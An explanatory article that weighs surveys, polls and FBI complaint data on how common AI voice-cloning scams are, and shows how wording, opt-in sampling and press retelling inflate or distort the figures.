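# How common are AI voice-cloning scams? What surveys and official figures show

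## What a voice-cloning scam is and what "how common" can mean

A voice clone is AI-generated speech made to sound like a particular person. In a voice-cloning scam, a criminal uses a clone to convince the listener that they are hearing someone they know or trust, and then asks for money. The best-known version is a phone call from a supposed son or granddaughter who claims to have crashed a car and to need bail.

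Estimates of how common AI voice-cloning scams are vary widely. Surveys commissioned by security firms and banks have found that 25 to 30% of adults have some experience of them. *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), from the antivirus company McAfee, put the figure at a quarter across seven countries. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records a little over $5 million in losses for 2025 from "distress scams", in which the caller poses as a loved one in trouble, but does not make clear how many of those calls involved a cloned voice. A quarter of American adults would be more than 60 million people, so the recorded losses would average less than ten cents per person.

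The two figures could both be correct because they measure different things. One counts people who have ever encountered the scam, either themselves or through someone they know, while the other totals the losses that victims reported to one agency in one year. How much of the gap this explains depends on exactly what each source counted and whether survey respondents could tell a cloned voice from an ordinary impostor.

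### How cloning works

Modern voice-cloning tools generate new speech, though many people think they rearrange words cut from old recordings. Jonathan Anderson, a computer-security lecturer, explained the process in *AI, Voice Cloning and Scams*, a 2023 podcast episode from AARP, the American organisation for older people. A developer first trains a model on speech in general. A user then uploads a sample of one person's voice, which shifts the model's output towards that person's tone and mannerisms, and types what the clone should say. Anderson cloned the podcast's presenter from about three minutes of recordings. The service cost $5 a month with 80% off the first month, so one dollar bought about 50,000 words in up to ten voices. As a safeguard against fraud, users had to tick a box promising not to commit it. Anderson thought a clone of his own voice was quite good, but his wife thought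 it sounded like a computer imitating him. A phone line would help to hide such flaws because it adds noise and weakens some frequencies.

Some tools already needed less than three minutes of audio. In March 2023, Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said that 30 seconds from a TikTok video was enough to clone a voice, whereas a year or two earlier it had taken a lot of audio (Fortune, 2023). That April, researchers at McAfee Labs found more than a dozen cloning tools online and tested one of the free ones on a colleague's voice. They got what they called an 85% match from three to four seconds of recording, and up to 95% with paid tiers and more training.

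Those percentages were the researchers' own judgements. The team listened to each clone and ranked its likeness as low (under 60%), medium (60 to 85%) or high (85% or more), taking into account things like pace and the sound of breathing. A score of 85% is therefore on the line between medium and high, and McAfee describes no panel of outside listeners. The test is decent evidence that a free tool could make a passable clone from very little audio in 2023, but it can't show how many relatives such a clone would have fooled. The researchers also found that unusual voices were harder to copy and that some tools handled emotion badly.

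Voice cloning no longer requires a paid service. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of openly licensed speech models that are free to download and use and can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The software converts the sample into a speaker embedding, a set of numbers that represents the voice. As text arrives, a language model predicts small units of sound in that voice, and a decoder turns them into audio. In the developers' tests, the first audio came out in about a tenth of a second, fast enough for conversation. If the user also supplies a transcript of the sample, the clone keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a taxonomy of the risks of synthetic voices, also notes that open models now offer top quality on local machines. A criminal who runs the model at home does not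 have to tick a box first, and no company has a log of what the clone said.

Listeners usually mistake a voice clone for the person it copies. In experiments reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The median participant answered "same" for 83% of the pairs that matched a real speaker with their clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of the same person and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones did not sound more human than real voices.

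### The family-emergency scam and other uses of a clone

The cloned voice is usually only a small part of the scam. AARP's *Grandparent Scams Take Advantage of Your Love for Your Family* describes how Gary Schildhorn heard his son's voice on the phone, crying about a car accident and an injured pregnant woman, and then dealt with a man who called himself Barry Goldstein and said he was the son's lawyer. A Canadian couple who lost thousands of dollars heard first from the "lawyer", who then put their "son" on the line. In both cases, the scammers needed the familiar voice for only a few sentences, and a stranger could handle the questions and the payment.

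Criminals ran this fraud, the family-emergency scam, long before they had AI. Some versions don't use a voice at all. McAfee cites a British one, carried out over WhatsApp messages, that took £1.5 million in reported losses in four months of 2022, and an Australian "Hi Mom" text-message scam that cost each victim $5,742 on average. The harsher variant, in which the caller claims to have kidnapped a relative, was called "virtual kidnapping" for several years before cloning became cheap, according to Route Fifty's *AI scam calls imitating familiar voices are a growing problem* (2023). Voice-cloning scams are hard to count because a sobbing "grandchild" on a bad line may be either a clone or a human actor.

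Scammers also use cloned voices in frauds that don't involve families. The FBI lists scammers who use them to ask staff to wire a payment, and others who promote fake investment clubs with AI-made videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives. *The Terrifying A.I. Scam That Uses Your Loved One's Voice* recounts a case that Hong Kong police announced in early 2024, in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video conference with people who only appeared to be the firm's senior staff. That sum is five times the FBI's distress-scam figure for all of 2025.

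National Trading Standards, a British consumer-protection body, has described a scheme in which the victim may never hear the cloned voice. According to Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for*, a caller conducts a harmless-seeming "lifestyle survey", and criminals use what they gather to clone the victim's voice. They then play the clone to businesses and payment providers as consent to a direct debit. Many victims do not notice the money leaving their accounts. They would answer "no" to any survey question about hearing a cloned voice, and the scheme falls outside the definition of a voice-cloning scam used here.

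### The Arizona call

The most famous case shows how hard it is to establish that a voice was cloned. On 20 January 2023, Jennifer DeStefano answered a call from an unknown number outside a dance studio in Scottsdale, Arizona, and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter Brianna, sobbing. A man then said he had the girl and demanded $1 million, which he later lowered to $50,000. DeStefano paid nothing, and within minutes she was talking on another phone to Brianna, who was safe at a ski resort with her father.

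In June that year DeStefano testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) hearing, where the witness list described her as "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam". But Karimi reported in *‘Mom, these bad men have me’* (CNN, 2023) that law enforcement had not verified whether the caller used AI. DeStefano was certain the voice was Brianna's, including its inflection and the way it cried, and her younger daughter also believed the screams were her sister's. DeStefano could not work out where a criminal would have found a sample of Brianna's voice. Brianna had a private TikTok account and a public Instagram account with videos from ski races.

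The emergency call doesn't settle it either. In the part of the recording that Karimi quotes, the dispatcher calls it "a very popular scam" and asks about gift cards, but doesn't mention AI. In her Senate testimony, DeStefano said another mother had told her that 911 was very familiar with an AI scam that copies voices. The dispatcher may have said more than CNN quoted.

Expert opinion at the time leaned slightly against a clone. Farid told CNN that, as far as he knew, the software of early 2023 could not reproduce the emotional range of a terrified child, but he would not rule it out. At least one existing technology might have helped. Fortune (2021) had described speech-to-speech tools, which convert a live speaker's voice into someone else's and so preserve more of the speaker's emotion. The call may also have involved no cloning, since earlier fake kidnappers had played generic recordings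 of people screaming. Loud Tree Media's *Jen Destefano Gets a Phone Call that Would Panic Any Parent*, a podcast page, still leaves open whether the voice was a deepfake, a good actor or a prank.

Nobody could establish whether the voice was cloned. Scottsdale police could not investigate because no crime had occurred, according to MeriTalk. After a similar call in nearby Chandler, police told 12News that such callers use burner phones and fake numbers and could be anywhere in the country. Michigan Public (2026) reported that forensic examiners can often tell whether a recording is genuine, but that the work takes time and local forces may lack the tools. Most live calls also leave no recording to examine. The only evidence in the Arizona case is that two frightened people recognized the voice, so it seems reasonable to call it only a possible clone. Most people who report such calls in surveys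 probably have similar or weaker evidence.

### Five things to count

"How common" can refer to at least five quantities. Assuming for this example that the voice in the Arizona call was a clone, the call adds a different number to each.

| Quantity | What the Arizona call adds |
|---|---|
| Has heard of the scam | Everyone who followed the news coverage |
| Knows someone targeted | Her family, her friends and the other parents at the studio |
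| Targeted (received an attempt, successful or not) | One person, or two with the daughter who listened in |
| Lost money | Nobody |
| Reported it | One emergency call, and an entry in FBI data only if she also filed a complaint there |

Survey headlines often merge two of these rows. McAfee's figure of one in four combines the 10% who said it had happened to them with the 15% who said it had happened to someone they knew. The second group can be large even when the scam is rare. Suppose, using illustrative but plausible numbers, that 2% of adults have been targeted and that each adult has 15 relatives and friends who would mention it. The chance that none of the 15 has been targeted is 0.98^15, or about 74%, so about 26% of adults would know someone who has been, enough for a headline of one in four.

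The period a figure covers matters about as much. McAfee asked whether people had experienced an AI voice scam and set no time limit, whereas the FBI's total covers a single calendar year. If 3% of adults were targeted each year, chosen at random each time, about 14% would have been targeted at least once in five years (1 minus 0.97 to the fifth power). A survey question about "ever" would then produce a figure nearly five times as high as one about the past 12 months, at the same underlying rate. An "ever" figure also tends to climb from one survey to the next because people who have been targeted stay in the count, so a rise between 2023 and 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that calls became more frequent.

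### Where the figures come from

Most of the large percentages come from opt-in samples of people who volunteered for an online panel, so nobody knows how likely any given adult was to be asked. These surveys are quick and cheap, and companies that sell scam protection commission many of them.

Probability samples are slower and cost more. The pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, and can therefore estimate how far the result is likely to be off by chance. AP-NORC, Gallup and Pew work this way in the United States. However, random selection doesn't correct the error when a respondent mistakes a human actor for an AI clone.

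Complaint data are counts of the reports that people choose to file with an agency, such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. They record incidents, with dates and sums of money, but leave out anyone who hung up and forgot about the call or was too embarrassed to report it. People who do file will mention a voice clone only if they suspected one.

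## Surveys commissioned by security firms and banks

McAfee's one-in-four figure comes from an online questionnaire. Between 13 and 19 April 2023, the market research company MSI-ACI emailed invitations to adults in seven countries, and 7,054 people completed the survey, about a thousand in each country. They answered the question "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?" Of these respondents, 36% had never heard of such scams.

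| Country | Happened to me | Happened to someone I know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14% | 18% | 32% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| Germany | 9% | 13% | 22% |
| France | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| India | 20% | 27% | 47% |
| Japan | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Australia | 7% | 11% | 18% |
| "Global" | 10% | 15% | 25% |

The "global" row is the simple average of seven roughly equal samples. The country totals add up to 178, which gives an average of 25.4%. Australia counts as much as India, which has about fifty times as many people. The average falls to about 22% without India and rises to 28% without Japan, so the headline figure depends a good deal on which countries were included.

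It isn't clear why India's figure is so high. McAfee found that 86% of Indian respondents shared their voice online at least once a week, compared with 52% of Americans, which would give scammers more to copy. But the British share was slightly higher than the American one, at 56%, and British respondents reported far fewer scams. An emailed questionnaire in India also probably reaches people who use the internet much more than the average Indian adult does.

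McAfee illustrates the results with five personal accounts taken from the comments under an FTC article, not from its own respondents. In two of them, the writer says the voice sounded just like the grandchild. In a third, a man called Joaquin describes a caller who claimed to have spoken two weeks earlier to a grandmother who had been dead for years, but he doesn't say whether the voice was familiar.

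### What McAfee's answers imply for the United States

McAfee gives no estimate of how many Americans lost money, but its percentages are enough to work one out, taking the adult population as about 260 million:

- 14% of 260 million is about 36 million people who say an AI voice scam happened to them.
- McAfee reports that 77% of "victims" lost money. Applied to the 36 million, that makes 28 million people, or 11% of all adults.
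- More than a third lost over $1,000. A third of 28 million is 9.3 million people, so total losses would exceed $9 billion.

The true total would have to be even higher, because McAfee also says that 11% of American victims lost between $5,000 and $15,000. Nationwide, that would be about 3 million people losing at least $15 billion. In the survey itself, 14% of the 1,009 Americans is 141 people. About 109 of them would have lost money, and about a dozen would have lost $5,000 or more.

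These totals are hard to believe. McAfee itself cites $2.6 billion in American losses to imposter scams of every kind in 2022. Later surveys that asked much broader questions also found fewer victims. Telecompetitor's *Trust in phone calls declines as AI voice scams spread* describes a survey by the call-protection company Hiya, in which one in 12 Americans had lost money to any phone scam over the year. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) found that 6% of Americans reported falling for a scam of any type in 2025. McAfee's question had no time limit, which explains some of the difference, but cheap cloning tools were still fairly new in April 2023.

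The 77% is probably the weakest step in the calculation, because McAfee does not clearly state whose answers it covers. Elsewhere McAfee uses "victim" for anyone who said the scam had happened to them, which supports the multiplication above. But the follow-up question may have gone only to people who engaged with the caller, or also to those who only knew someone affected. The figure also pools all seven countries. In India the share was 83%, according to Editorji's *Almost half of Indians experience AI-enabled fake voice scams*. If the 77% does cover everyone who said the scam happened to them, removing India lowers it only to about 75%. Even a loss rate of 20% would leave 7 million American victims, so the 14% probably includes many people who never heard a cloned voice.

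### Starling Bank's 28%

Mortar Research surveyed 3,010 UK adults for Starling, a British online bank, between 21 and 23 August 2024, and described the sample as representative. Starling Bank's *AI voice cloning scams could catch millions out* (2024) reports that 28% "think" a scammer has tried a cloned voice on them in the previous 12 months, which would be about 15 million people. It also reports that 46% of UK adults did not know this type of scam existed.

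The two results are somewhat hard to reconcile. If only the 54% of respondents who knew of the scam could say they had been targeted, then the 28% who said so make up 52% of that group. Perhaps the survey explained the scam before asking about it. Starling Bank says that respondents gave their level of concern after a prompt about what the scams involve, but not whether that prompt came before the question about being targeted. If it did, some people would have learned of the scam just before trying to remember a call that matched it.

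In the same release, the average respondent reported five fraud attempts of all kinds in the past 12 months, which allows a rough check of the 28% figure. If 28% of people had received just one voice-clone attempt each, clones would make up about one in 18 fraud attempts (0.28 of every 5). That seems high for 2024, given how many fraud attempts are mass-produced texts and emails.

Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases*, the page for the campaign that the survey launched, says that "AI voice cloning isn't an issue our customers have reported." This doesn't refute the survey, since customers don't have to tell their bank about a call that failed. But 8% of respondents said they would send whatever a friend or relative asked for in such a call, even if it seemed strange. If 8% of the 15 million had done so, about 1.2 million people would have paid, and some of them would presumably have banked with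 Starling.

### Repeated surveys and the question of a trend

Hiya asked about deepfake voice calls in two successive surveys, each of about 12,000 people in the same six countries. In January 2025, according to Hiya's *AI Deepfake Fraud Calls Dominate Q4 Scams, Costing Consumers Millions*, 31% of Americans, 27% of Canadians and 26% of Britons reported one in the past year. The share across all six countries was "more than one-third", so the average for France, Germany and Spain must have been about 39% or higher. A year later, Hiya's *State of the Call 2026* (2026) put the American figure at one in four. Hiya's *AI is making voice fraud worse, both in volume and in targeting* put the six-country figure at 31%, with another 15% who did not know.

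In McAfee's later *State of the Scamiverse* (2026), one in ten Americans said they had experienced a voice-clone scam. Android Headlines' *AI scams are getting too real* gives the British figure as 7%. Lindberg's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026) reports a figure of 29.7% from an American survey by Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app. The polling firm Centiment ran the Truecaller survey online with 1,614 adults.

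| Survey | When | Period asked about | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | April 2023 | Ever | 14% | 8% |
| Starling Bank | August 2024 | Past year | – | 28% |
| Hiya | January 2025 | Past year | 31% | 26% |
| Hiya | December 2025 to January 2026 | Past year | 25% | – |
| McAfee | Published January 2026 | Ever | 10% | 7% |
| Truecaller | February to March 2026 | Past year | 30% | – |

These figures do not establish an upward trend. By the third row, the reported British rate has more than tripled in under two years, but the later McAfee survey puts it back at 7%. The figures vary much more by sponsor than by date. Whenever a company asked twice, the share was lower the second time.

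The falls are not good evidence of a decline either. An "ever" figure should hardly fall, yet McAfee's American one dropped from 14% to 10%. Either the samples differed, or the question did, or people had become less ready to blame AI for a strange call. The "past year" figures should also be smaller than the "ever" figures from early 2026, but they are two to four times as large. Differences in wording and sampling must therefore account for at least 15 percentage points in the United States, which is more than McAfee's entire estimate.

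The surveys differ in how they describe the scam. McAfee asked about an "AI Voice Scam" and left respondents to decide what that meant. Hiya describes a deepfake voice call in its later survey as one in which scammers clone the voice of someone the victim recognizes. Its description of the earlier survey was broader and included criminals who impersonate banks and government agencies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Quarter of Brits Report Deepfake Phone Scams* reported that the most common subject of deepfake calls at that time was banking (11%), followed by insurance, holiday bookings and deliveries (8% each). A call in which a synthetic voice reads out a bank's script would not fit the later description, because the voice isn't copied from anyone the victim knows. If the questions changed in line with the descriptions, the narrower definition could explain some of the fall from 31% to 25%.

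Truecaller's question covered calls that imitated a family member, a celebrity or a public figure. Digital IT News' *Truecaller Report* gives a fuller version of the question, in which the call also had to have "felt more convincing than any scam they had previously encountered". That condition should have lowered the figure, but including celebrities and public figures probably raised it by more.

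Truecaller's other percentages suggest that some of these calls were not scams. In the survey, 74.5% of respondents said that a scam call or text had targeted them in the past year. Among those who lost money (24.8% of the sample), 53% reported a deepfake call, as did 22% of those who were targeted but kept their money (49.7% of the sample). These respondents make up 0.53 × 24.8 + 0.22 × 49.7, or about 24% of the sample, but the headline figure is almost 30%. So nearly 6% of the sample seem to have reported a deepfake call without reporting any scam call or text. They may have heard an AI imitation of a politician in a campaign call, for example, or clicked through the questions carelessly.

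The survey shows that encountering a deepfake and losing money to a scam are correlated, but not that deepfakes "more than double the likelihood that a scam succeeds", as Lindberg concludes from the 53% and the 22%. People who receive many scam calls are more likely both to encounter a deepfake and to lose money to something else. People who lost money also have a reason to remember the voice as convincing.

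Hiya's loss figures have a problem similar to McAfee's. In the January 2025 survey, 34% of Americans who had received a deepfake call said they lost money, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Since 31% had received one, this implies that 10.5% of American adults lost money to deepfake calls in a single year. Hiya's next survey found that about 8% had lost money to phone scams of any kind, although the company described the number of people losing money as steady. Victims of one type of phone scam cannot outnumber victims of all phone scams, so at least one of these percentages must be wrong or describe a different group.

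Broader questions produce even higher figures. Credit One Bank's *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers* (2026) found that 40% of respondents had faced an "AI financial scam", and Malwarebytes' *AI scams* (2026) found that half had encountered an "AI-driven scam". Both figures are poor measures of voice cloning, since a fake photograph or a chatbot-written email could count.

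### How the figures change in retelling

Starling's release words its main result in three ways. The headline says over a quarter of UK adults were "targeted in the past year", the first bullet point says they "think" they were, and the body text says they "say" they were. News outlets' wording also varied. Shaw (2024), in *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank*, wrote that people "believe they have potentially been targeted", which is if anything more cautious than the bank's wording. NDTV's *UK Bank Warns Of AI Voice Cloning Scams Targeting Millions* reported that they "had been targeted".

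Journalists then turned the survey result into a count of cases. CNN wrote that the scams "have already affected hundreds", apparently because 28% of 3,010 respondents is about 840 people. On the day of Starling's release, Davis (2024) wrote in *AI Cloning Hoax Can Copy Your Voice in 3 Seconds*, an article for the business magazine Entrepreneur, that the bank "is dealing with hundreds of cases". Davis cites CNN elsewhere in the article, so the phrase may have come from there. Starling mentioned no cases in its release and said on its campaign page that customers had reported none.

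Which?, the British consumer organisation, made a similar mistake with Hiya's figures. The headline of its *Deepfake phone calls* says that a quarter of scam calls in the UK are powered by AI, but the article correctly reports that a quarter of UK consumers had received a deepfake call in the past year. *The biggest scams of 2025* (Ramsey, 2025), a round-up in Which? magazine that December, repeated the headline's mistake.

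The two statements imply very different numbers of AI calls. British consumers received about four scam calls a month in 2023, or 48 a year, according to Total Telecom's *16% of UK consumers fell victim to phone scams in 2023*. If a quarter of those used AI, the average person would get 12 AI calls a year and almost everyone would have had at least one. If instead 26% of people received one AI call each, the average would be 0.26 AI calls out of 48, or about 0.5%. The true share could be higher if some people received several, but nothing in the survey supports a quarter.

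The mistake may have arisen because Hiya's report mixed two kinds of data. The company flags nuisance and fraud calls on its network, and it also surveys consumers. The deepfake percentages came from the survey.

Press reports of the losses were also inconsistent. From the same January 2025 survey, Infosecurity Magazine gave the average British loss to voice fraud as £595, while Which? gave £13,342, over 22 times as much. BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud calls target consumer cash* gave £1,479, which is the Canadian average in Canadian dollars, mislabelled as pounds. *Scam calls* (Ramsey, 2026), which covered Hiya's next survey, reported both the deepfake share and the average British loss (£784) as survey results. The loss figure was for phone scams in general.

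Coverage of that later survey misreported the direction of change. The headline of TechRadar's *Deepfake worries hit a new high* gave the American figure of one in four, though Hiya had reported 31% a year earlier. Hiya encouraged this reading by writing in *State of the Call* (2026) that consumers "are seeing more deepfake calls", although the share in its surveys fell both in the United States and across the six countries.

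Some of these claims have entered reference sources. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a public database of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026), states that deepfake calls "have targeted one in four Americans" without mentioning that the figure came from a survey. The summary is labelled as AI-generated. A researcher who cites the database for this figure would in effect be citing Hiya's press release.

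McAfee's 77% was also repeated with more certainty than McAfee gave it. Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* presented it in the headline as the share of people receiving such a call who lost money. McAfee's word "victims" could be read that way, but voice cloning would then be a remarkably effective fraud.

### What the sponsors sell, and what their surveys can catch

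All four sponsors benefit when people worry about these calls. McAfee sells antivirus software and identity monitoring, and recommends the latter as a defence in its report. Hiya sells call screening to mobile operators and voice-deepfake detection to businesses. In its 2026 release, Hiya argues that operators need to build AI into their networks, and warns them that 38% of subscribers would probably switch provider if they felt unprotected. Lindberg closes the Truecaller article by asking readers to download the app. Starling benefits less directly, because it sells bank accounts and the remedy it promotes, a secret phrase agreed with family and friends, is free.

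A sponsor can get a high number without inventing results, by choosing a broad question and publicizing the most striking answer. In Hiya's survey, one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake call, and another 24% weren't sure they could tell one from a real call. Hiya added the two groups together and announced that "nearly half the population" had either encountered AI voice fraud or could not distinguish it from a real call, although the second group may never have received a suspicious call.

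Still, these surveys can find scams and attempted scams that official records mostly miss. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, only 28% of people who had fallen for a scam had reported it to local or state authorities, and 15% to federal law enforcement. People who recognized the scam and hung up have even less reason to file a complaint, so counting attempts requires surveying people who never filed one.

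Surveys can also record harm that doesn't involve money. One of Hiya's respondents described a call to their 90-year-old mother from someone posing as her grandson, who said he was in jail and needed money. Another daughter was in the house and they paid nothing, but for many months afterwards the mother refused to answer the phone unless someone was with her.

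## Random-sample surveys and the reasons answers can mislead

Three American pollsters have recently asked random samples of adults about scams. Each measured something broader than voice cloning, such as impersonation of relatives by any method or money lost to any scam, and none published a separate figure for cloned-voice calls. Voice-cloning scams should be rarer than these broader categories, yet several of the commissioned surveys report higher rates for them.

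### Impersonated friends and relatives

AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,133 American adults between 19 and 23 February 2026. They belonged to a panel recruited at random from a list that covers about 97% of the country's household population. Nearly all (1,115) said they receive calls, texts, emails or online messages they suspect are scams. AP-NORC asked this group which of twelve types of scam they had encountered over "the past few years". Only 14% chose "Impersonating a friend or relative", compared with 58% for parcel deliveries and 53% for banks and lenders. The share choosing it was 21% among people aged 60 and over and 6% among those under 30, which fits a fraud often aimed at grandparents.

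Much of that 14% must have nothing to do with cloned voices. A "Hi Mom" text would count, as would a phone call from a human impersonator. One woman in her twenties told Gallup about a message from a friend's hijacked social media account asking to borrow $60. The friend had asked her for money before, so the request didn't seem odd.

Hiya and Truecaller, however, found that 25 to 30% of Americans had received a cloned-voice call in a single year. That is about twice AP-NORC's figure of 14% for impersonation of friends and relatives through any channel over several years. Chance does not explain the difference, because the AP-NORC poll's margin of error is 4 points for results near 50% but just under 3 points for a result of 14%, which gives a range of about 11 to 17%.

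Some of the clones may have imitated people other than family and friends, since Truecaller also counted public figures and Hiya counted anyone the victim recognizes. Someone who heard a cloned celebrity recommend a cryptocurrency would probably have ticked "Cryptocurrency" on AP-NORC's list. But for such calls to explain the gap between Hiya's 25% and AP-NORC's 14%, at least 11% of adults must have received cloned-voice calls that imitated only people outside their family and friends. That share would have to be higher if some of AP-NORC's 14% didn't hear a cloned voice, or heard one in a different year.

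People also tend to tick too few boxes in a long list. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008), who compared yes/no questions by telephone with tick-box lists online, noted that respondents endorse significantly more options when they must answer yes or no to each one. In an experiment with 4,581 adults, Pew Research Center (2019) gave half of them a select-all list of misfortunes, such as losing a home to foreclosure, and asked the other half a yes/no question about each. Pew concluded in *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* that the yes/no format was more accurate.

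MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* puts the gap between the two formats in Pew's experiment at about 7 points. Adding 7 points to AP-NORC's 14% gives 21%, which is still below Hiya's figure. In the other studies it lists, the gap ranges from almost nothing to 24 points. The 24-point gap would remove the contradiction, but it is more than three times the next largest. Underticking and clones of non-relatives probably both explain part of the discrepancy, but they could explain all of it only under generous assumptions.

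### How many people lose money

Gallup's survey, which found that 6% of Americans lost money to a scam in 2025, was a joint project with the Stop Scams Alliance. Its funders included JPMorganChase, the American Bankers Association Foundation, Navy Federal Credit Union, AT&T, Meta, Match Group and the anti-fraud companies Feedzai and Netcraft. The funders' interests differ, because anti-fraud companies gain from a large estimate, while banks and social media platforms are among those the public expects to stop scams.

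Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults, and 24% said a scammer had tricked them out of money at some time in their adult lives. Gallup also asked 472 people whose households had lost money in 2025 to describe the costliest scam of the year, and 15% of these scams began with a phone call. Multiplying the share of adults who lost money in 2025 (5.8% before rounding) by 15% gives 0.87%, so just under 1% of adults, or about 2.3 million people, lost money that year to a scam that started by phone.

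This is a rough figure. The 15% is based on a small number of scams, so the true share could be anywhere from about 11 to 19%, and the figure doesn't count a person's second scam of the year. Scammers also move people to the phone after first contacting them another way, and calls played some part in 45% of the scams. Using 45% instead of 15% raises the result to 2.6% of adults.

McAfee's percentages, by contrast, imply that 11% of American adults had lost money to AI voice scams by April 2023. Because that figure covers losses at any time in the past, it is fairer to compare it with other surveys' lifetime figures. Gallup found that 24% had ever lost money to a scam, AP-NORC found 17%, and Pew found that 21% had lost money to an online scam or attack. If the 11% were right, voice-cloning victims would make up between just under half and nearly two-thirds of everyone who had ever lost money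 to a scam.

Victims told Gallup that 12% of the scams included "AI or a deepfake", which implies that about 0.7% of adults lost money this way in a year. The category is wider than voice cloning, since a fake photograph would qualify, and Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. Scammers most often posed as tech support workers (19%), bank employees (15%), officials or police officers (14%) and financial advisers (13%). Gallup does not mention relatives among the most common roles.

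The Pew survey did not ask about cloned voices. For *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, Gottfried, Park and Anderson (2025) surveyed 9,397 adults in April 2025 about six kinds of scam and attack. The only question about AI was about the future, and 68% thought AI would make online scams and attacks more common. The closest question about personal experience covered any scam email, text or call that led someone to give away personal information, and 8% said this had happened to them in the past 12 months.

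### Bogus answers in opt-in samples

The main weakness of random samples is that most people invited never take part. The response rate, counting everyone who declined at any stage, was 6.6% for AP-NORC's poll and 3% for Pew's. People who take part may differ from those who don't in ways that weighting by age, education and other traits fails to correct. But these panels avoid the main problem with opt-in samples, which is that people can sign up uninvited to collect the rewards.

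In a November 2024 opt-in survey, Pew asked 11,114 people trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*).

| Claim | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Uses Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew made up | 6% |
| Received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920 | 9% |
| Has visited the International Space Station | 10% |
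| Has served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were ever built | 8% |
| At least one of the above | 18% |

Many of these respondents are trying to finish quickly and collect a reward, and they often think answering "yes" will keep them in the survey. Before any screening, 7% of the sample said yes to at least ten of 15 other yes/no questions. In a similar Pew study from 2023, the share was 8% in opt-in samples and 1% to 2% in random-sample panels.

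False answers of this kind distort a survey most when the true figure is small. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked its random-sample panel the same question, in the same words, a month later and got 3%. In an earlier opt-in experiment, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Bogus respondents often claim to be young, possibly to get past screening questions. If a voice-clone survey found far more targets among under-30s than among pensioners, that would be a reason to doubt it. AP-NORC found the opposite pattern for impersonated relatives.

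A margin of error does not account for false answers. It estimates how much a result would vary by chance if the pollster drew another random sample of the same size, and it assumes that the answers are true. By the usual formula, the 10% who said they had visited the space station has a margin of about 0.6 points. The survey would therefore give a precise but false estimate that around 27 million Americans had been there. A larger sample would narrow the margin without making the estimate more accurate, because the number of false answers would grow in proportion. AP-NORC notes that sampling error is only one of many possible sources of error, even in its own random sample.

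In McAfee's later survey, one in ten Americans said they had experienced a voice-clone scam, the same share as claimed to have been in space. An opt-in survey can therefore produce 10% when the true figure is practically zero, though this doesn't show that McAfee's respondents were lying. Screening can reduce the problem, and the commissioned surveys may have done it well. In Pew's test, removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of respondents who habitually answered yes from 7% to 1%. Bogus answers alone are unlikely to explain results of 25 or 30%, since only 18% of Pew's sample failed any of the four trap questions.

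### Mistaking a human voice for a clone

Sincere respondents can be wrong too. Someone who gets a call from a fake grandson usually learns soon that the caller was an impostor, but not whether the voice was a clone. Most listening experiments test whether people can tell an AI voice from a genuine recording, which is slightly different, but they still give some idea of how often people suspect AI when there is none.

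Whether people judge a human voice to be AI depends heavily on what they expect to hear. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings in three experiments, telling participants that some of the voices they would hear were AI-generated. Participants judged 38% of the human recordings to be AI when the other voices were clones of the same speakers. The share was 19% when the others were generic AI voices, which were easier to spot, and 28% when the set included both clones and generic AI voices. These rates are too high to apply to ordinary phone calls, because at least half of the voices in each experiment were synthetic. But the doubling from 19% to 38% came entirely from changing the other voices. News coverage of voice cloning, or a survey question that describes it, could make people similarly suspicious of a call they remember.

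*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell human speakers from AI voices in the openings of scam calls. The 16 clips used the same scripts for both, covering bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes. The most common answer was "AI" for five of the eight human clips and "human" for six of the eight AI clips. Average accuracy was 37.5%, which the researchers describe as worse than guessing, though they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. The experiment was also very small and used generic AI voices instead of clones. The listeners' reasons may be more informative than their scores. They took "um" and pauses as signs of a human, and flat delivery as a sign of a machine. Some labelled a clip AI because they assumed that banks use automated callers. When a human read the bank script urgently, 68% of listeners thought the voice was AI.

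A familiar voice may be easier to judge. *Bank issues urgent scam warning as criminals use AI voice cloning* (Laleye, 2024) describes a University College London study by Carolyn McGettigan, one of Lavan's co-authors. Participants picked out the authentic voice 48% of the time when they did not know the speaker, no better than chance, and 88% of the time when the speaker was a friend. Laleye gives no sample size and doesn't say how the clones were made, so both figures warrant some caution.

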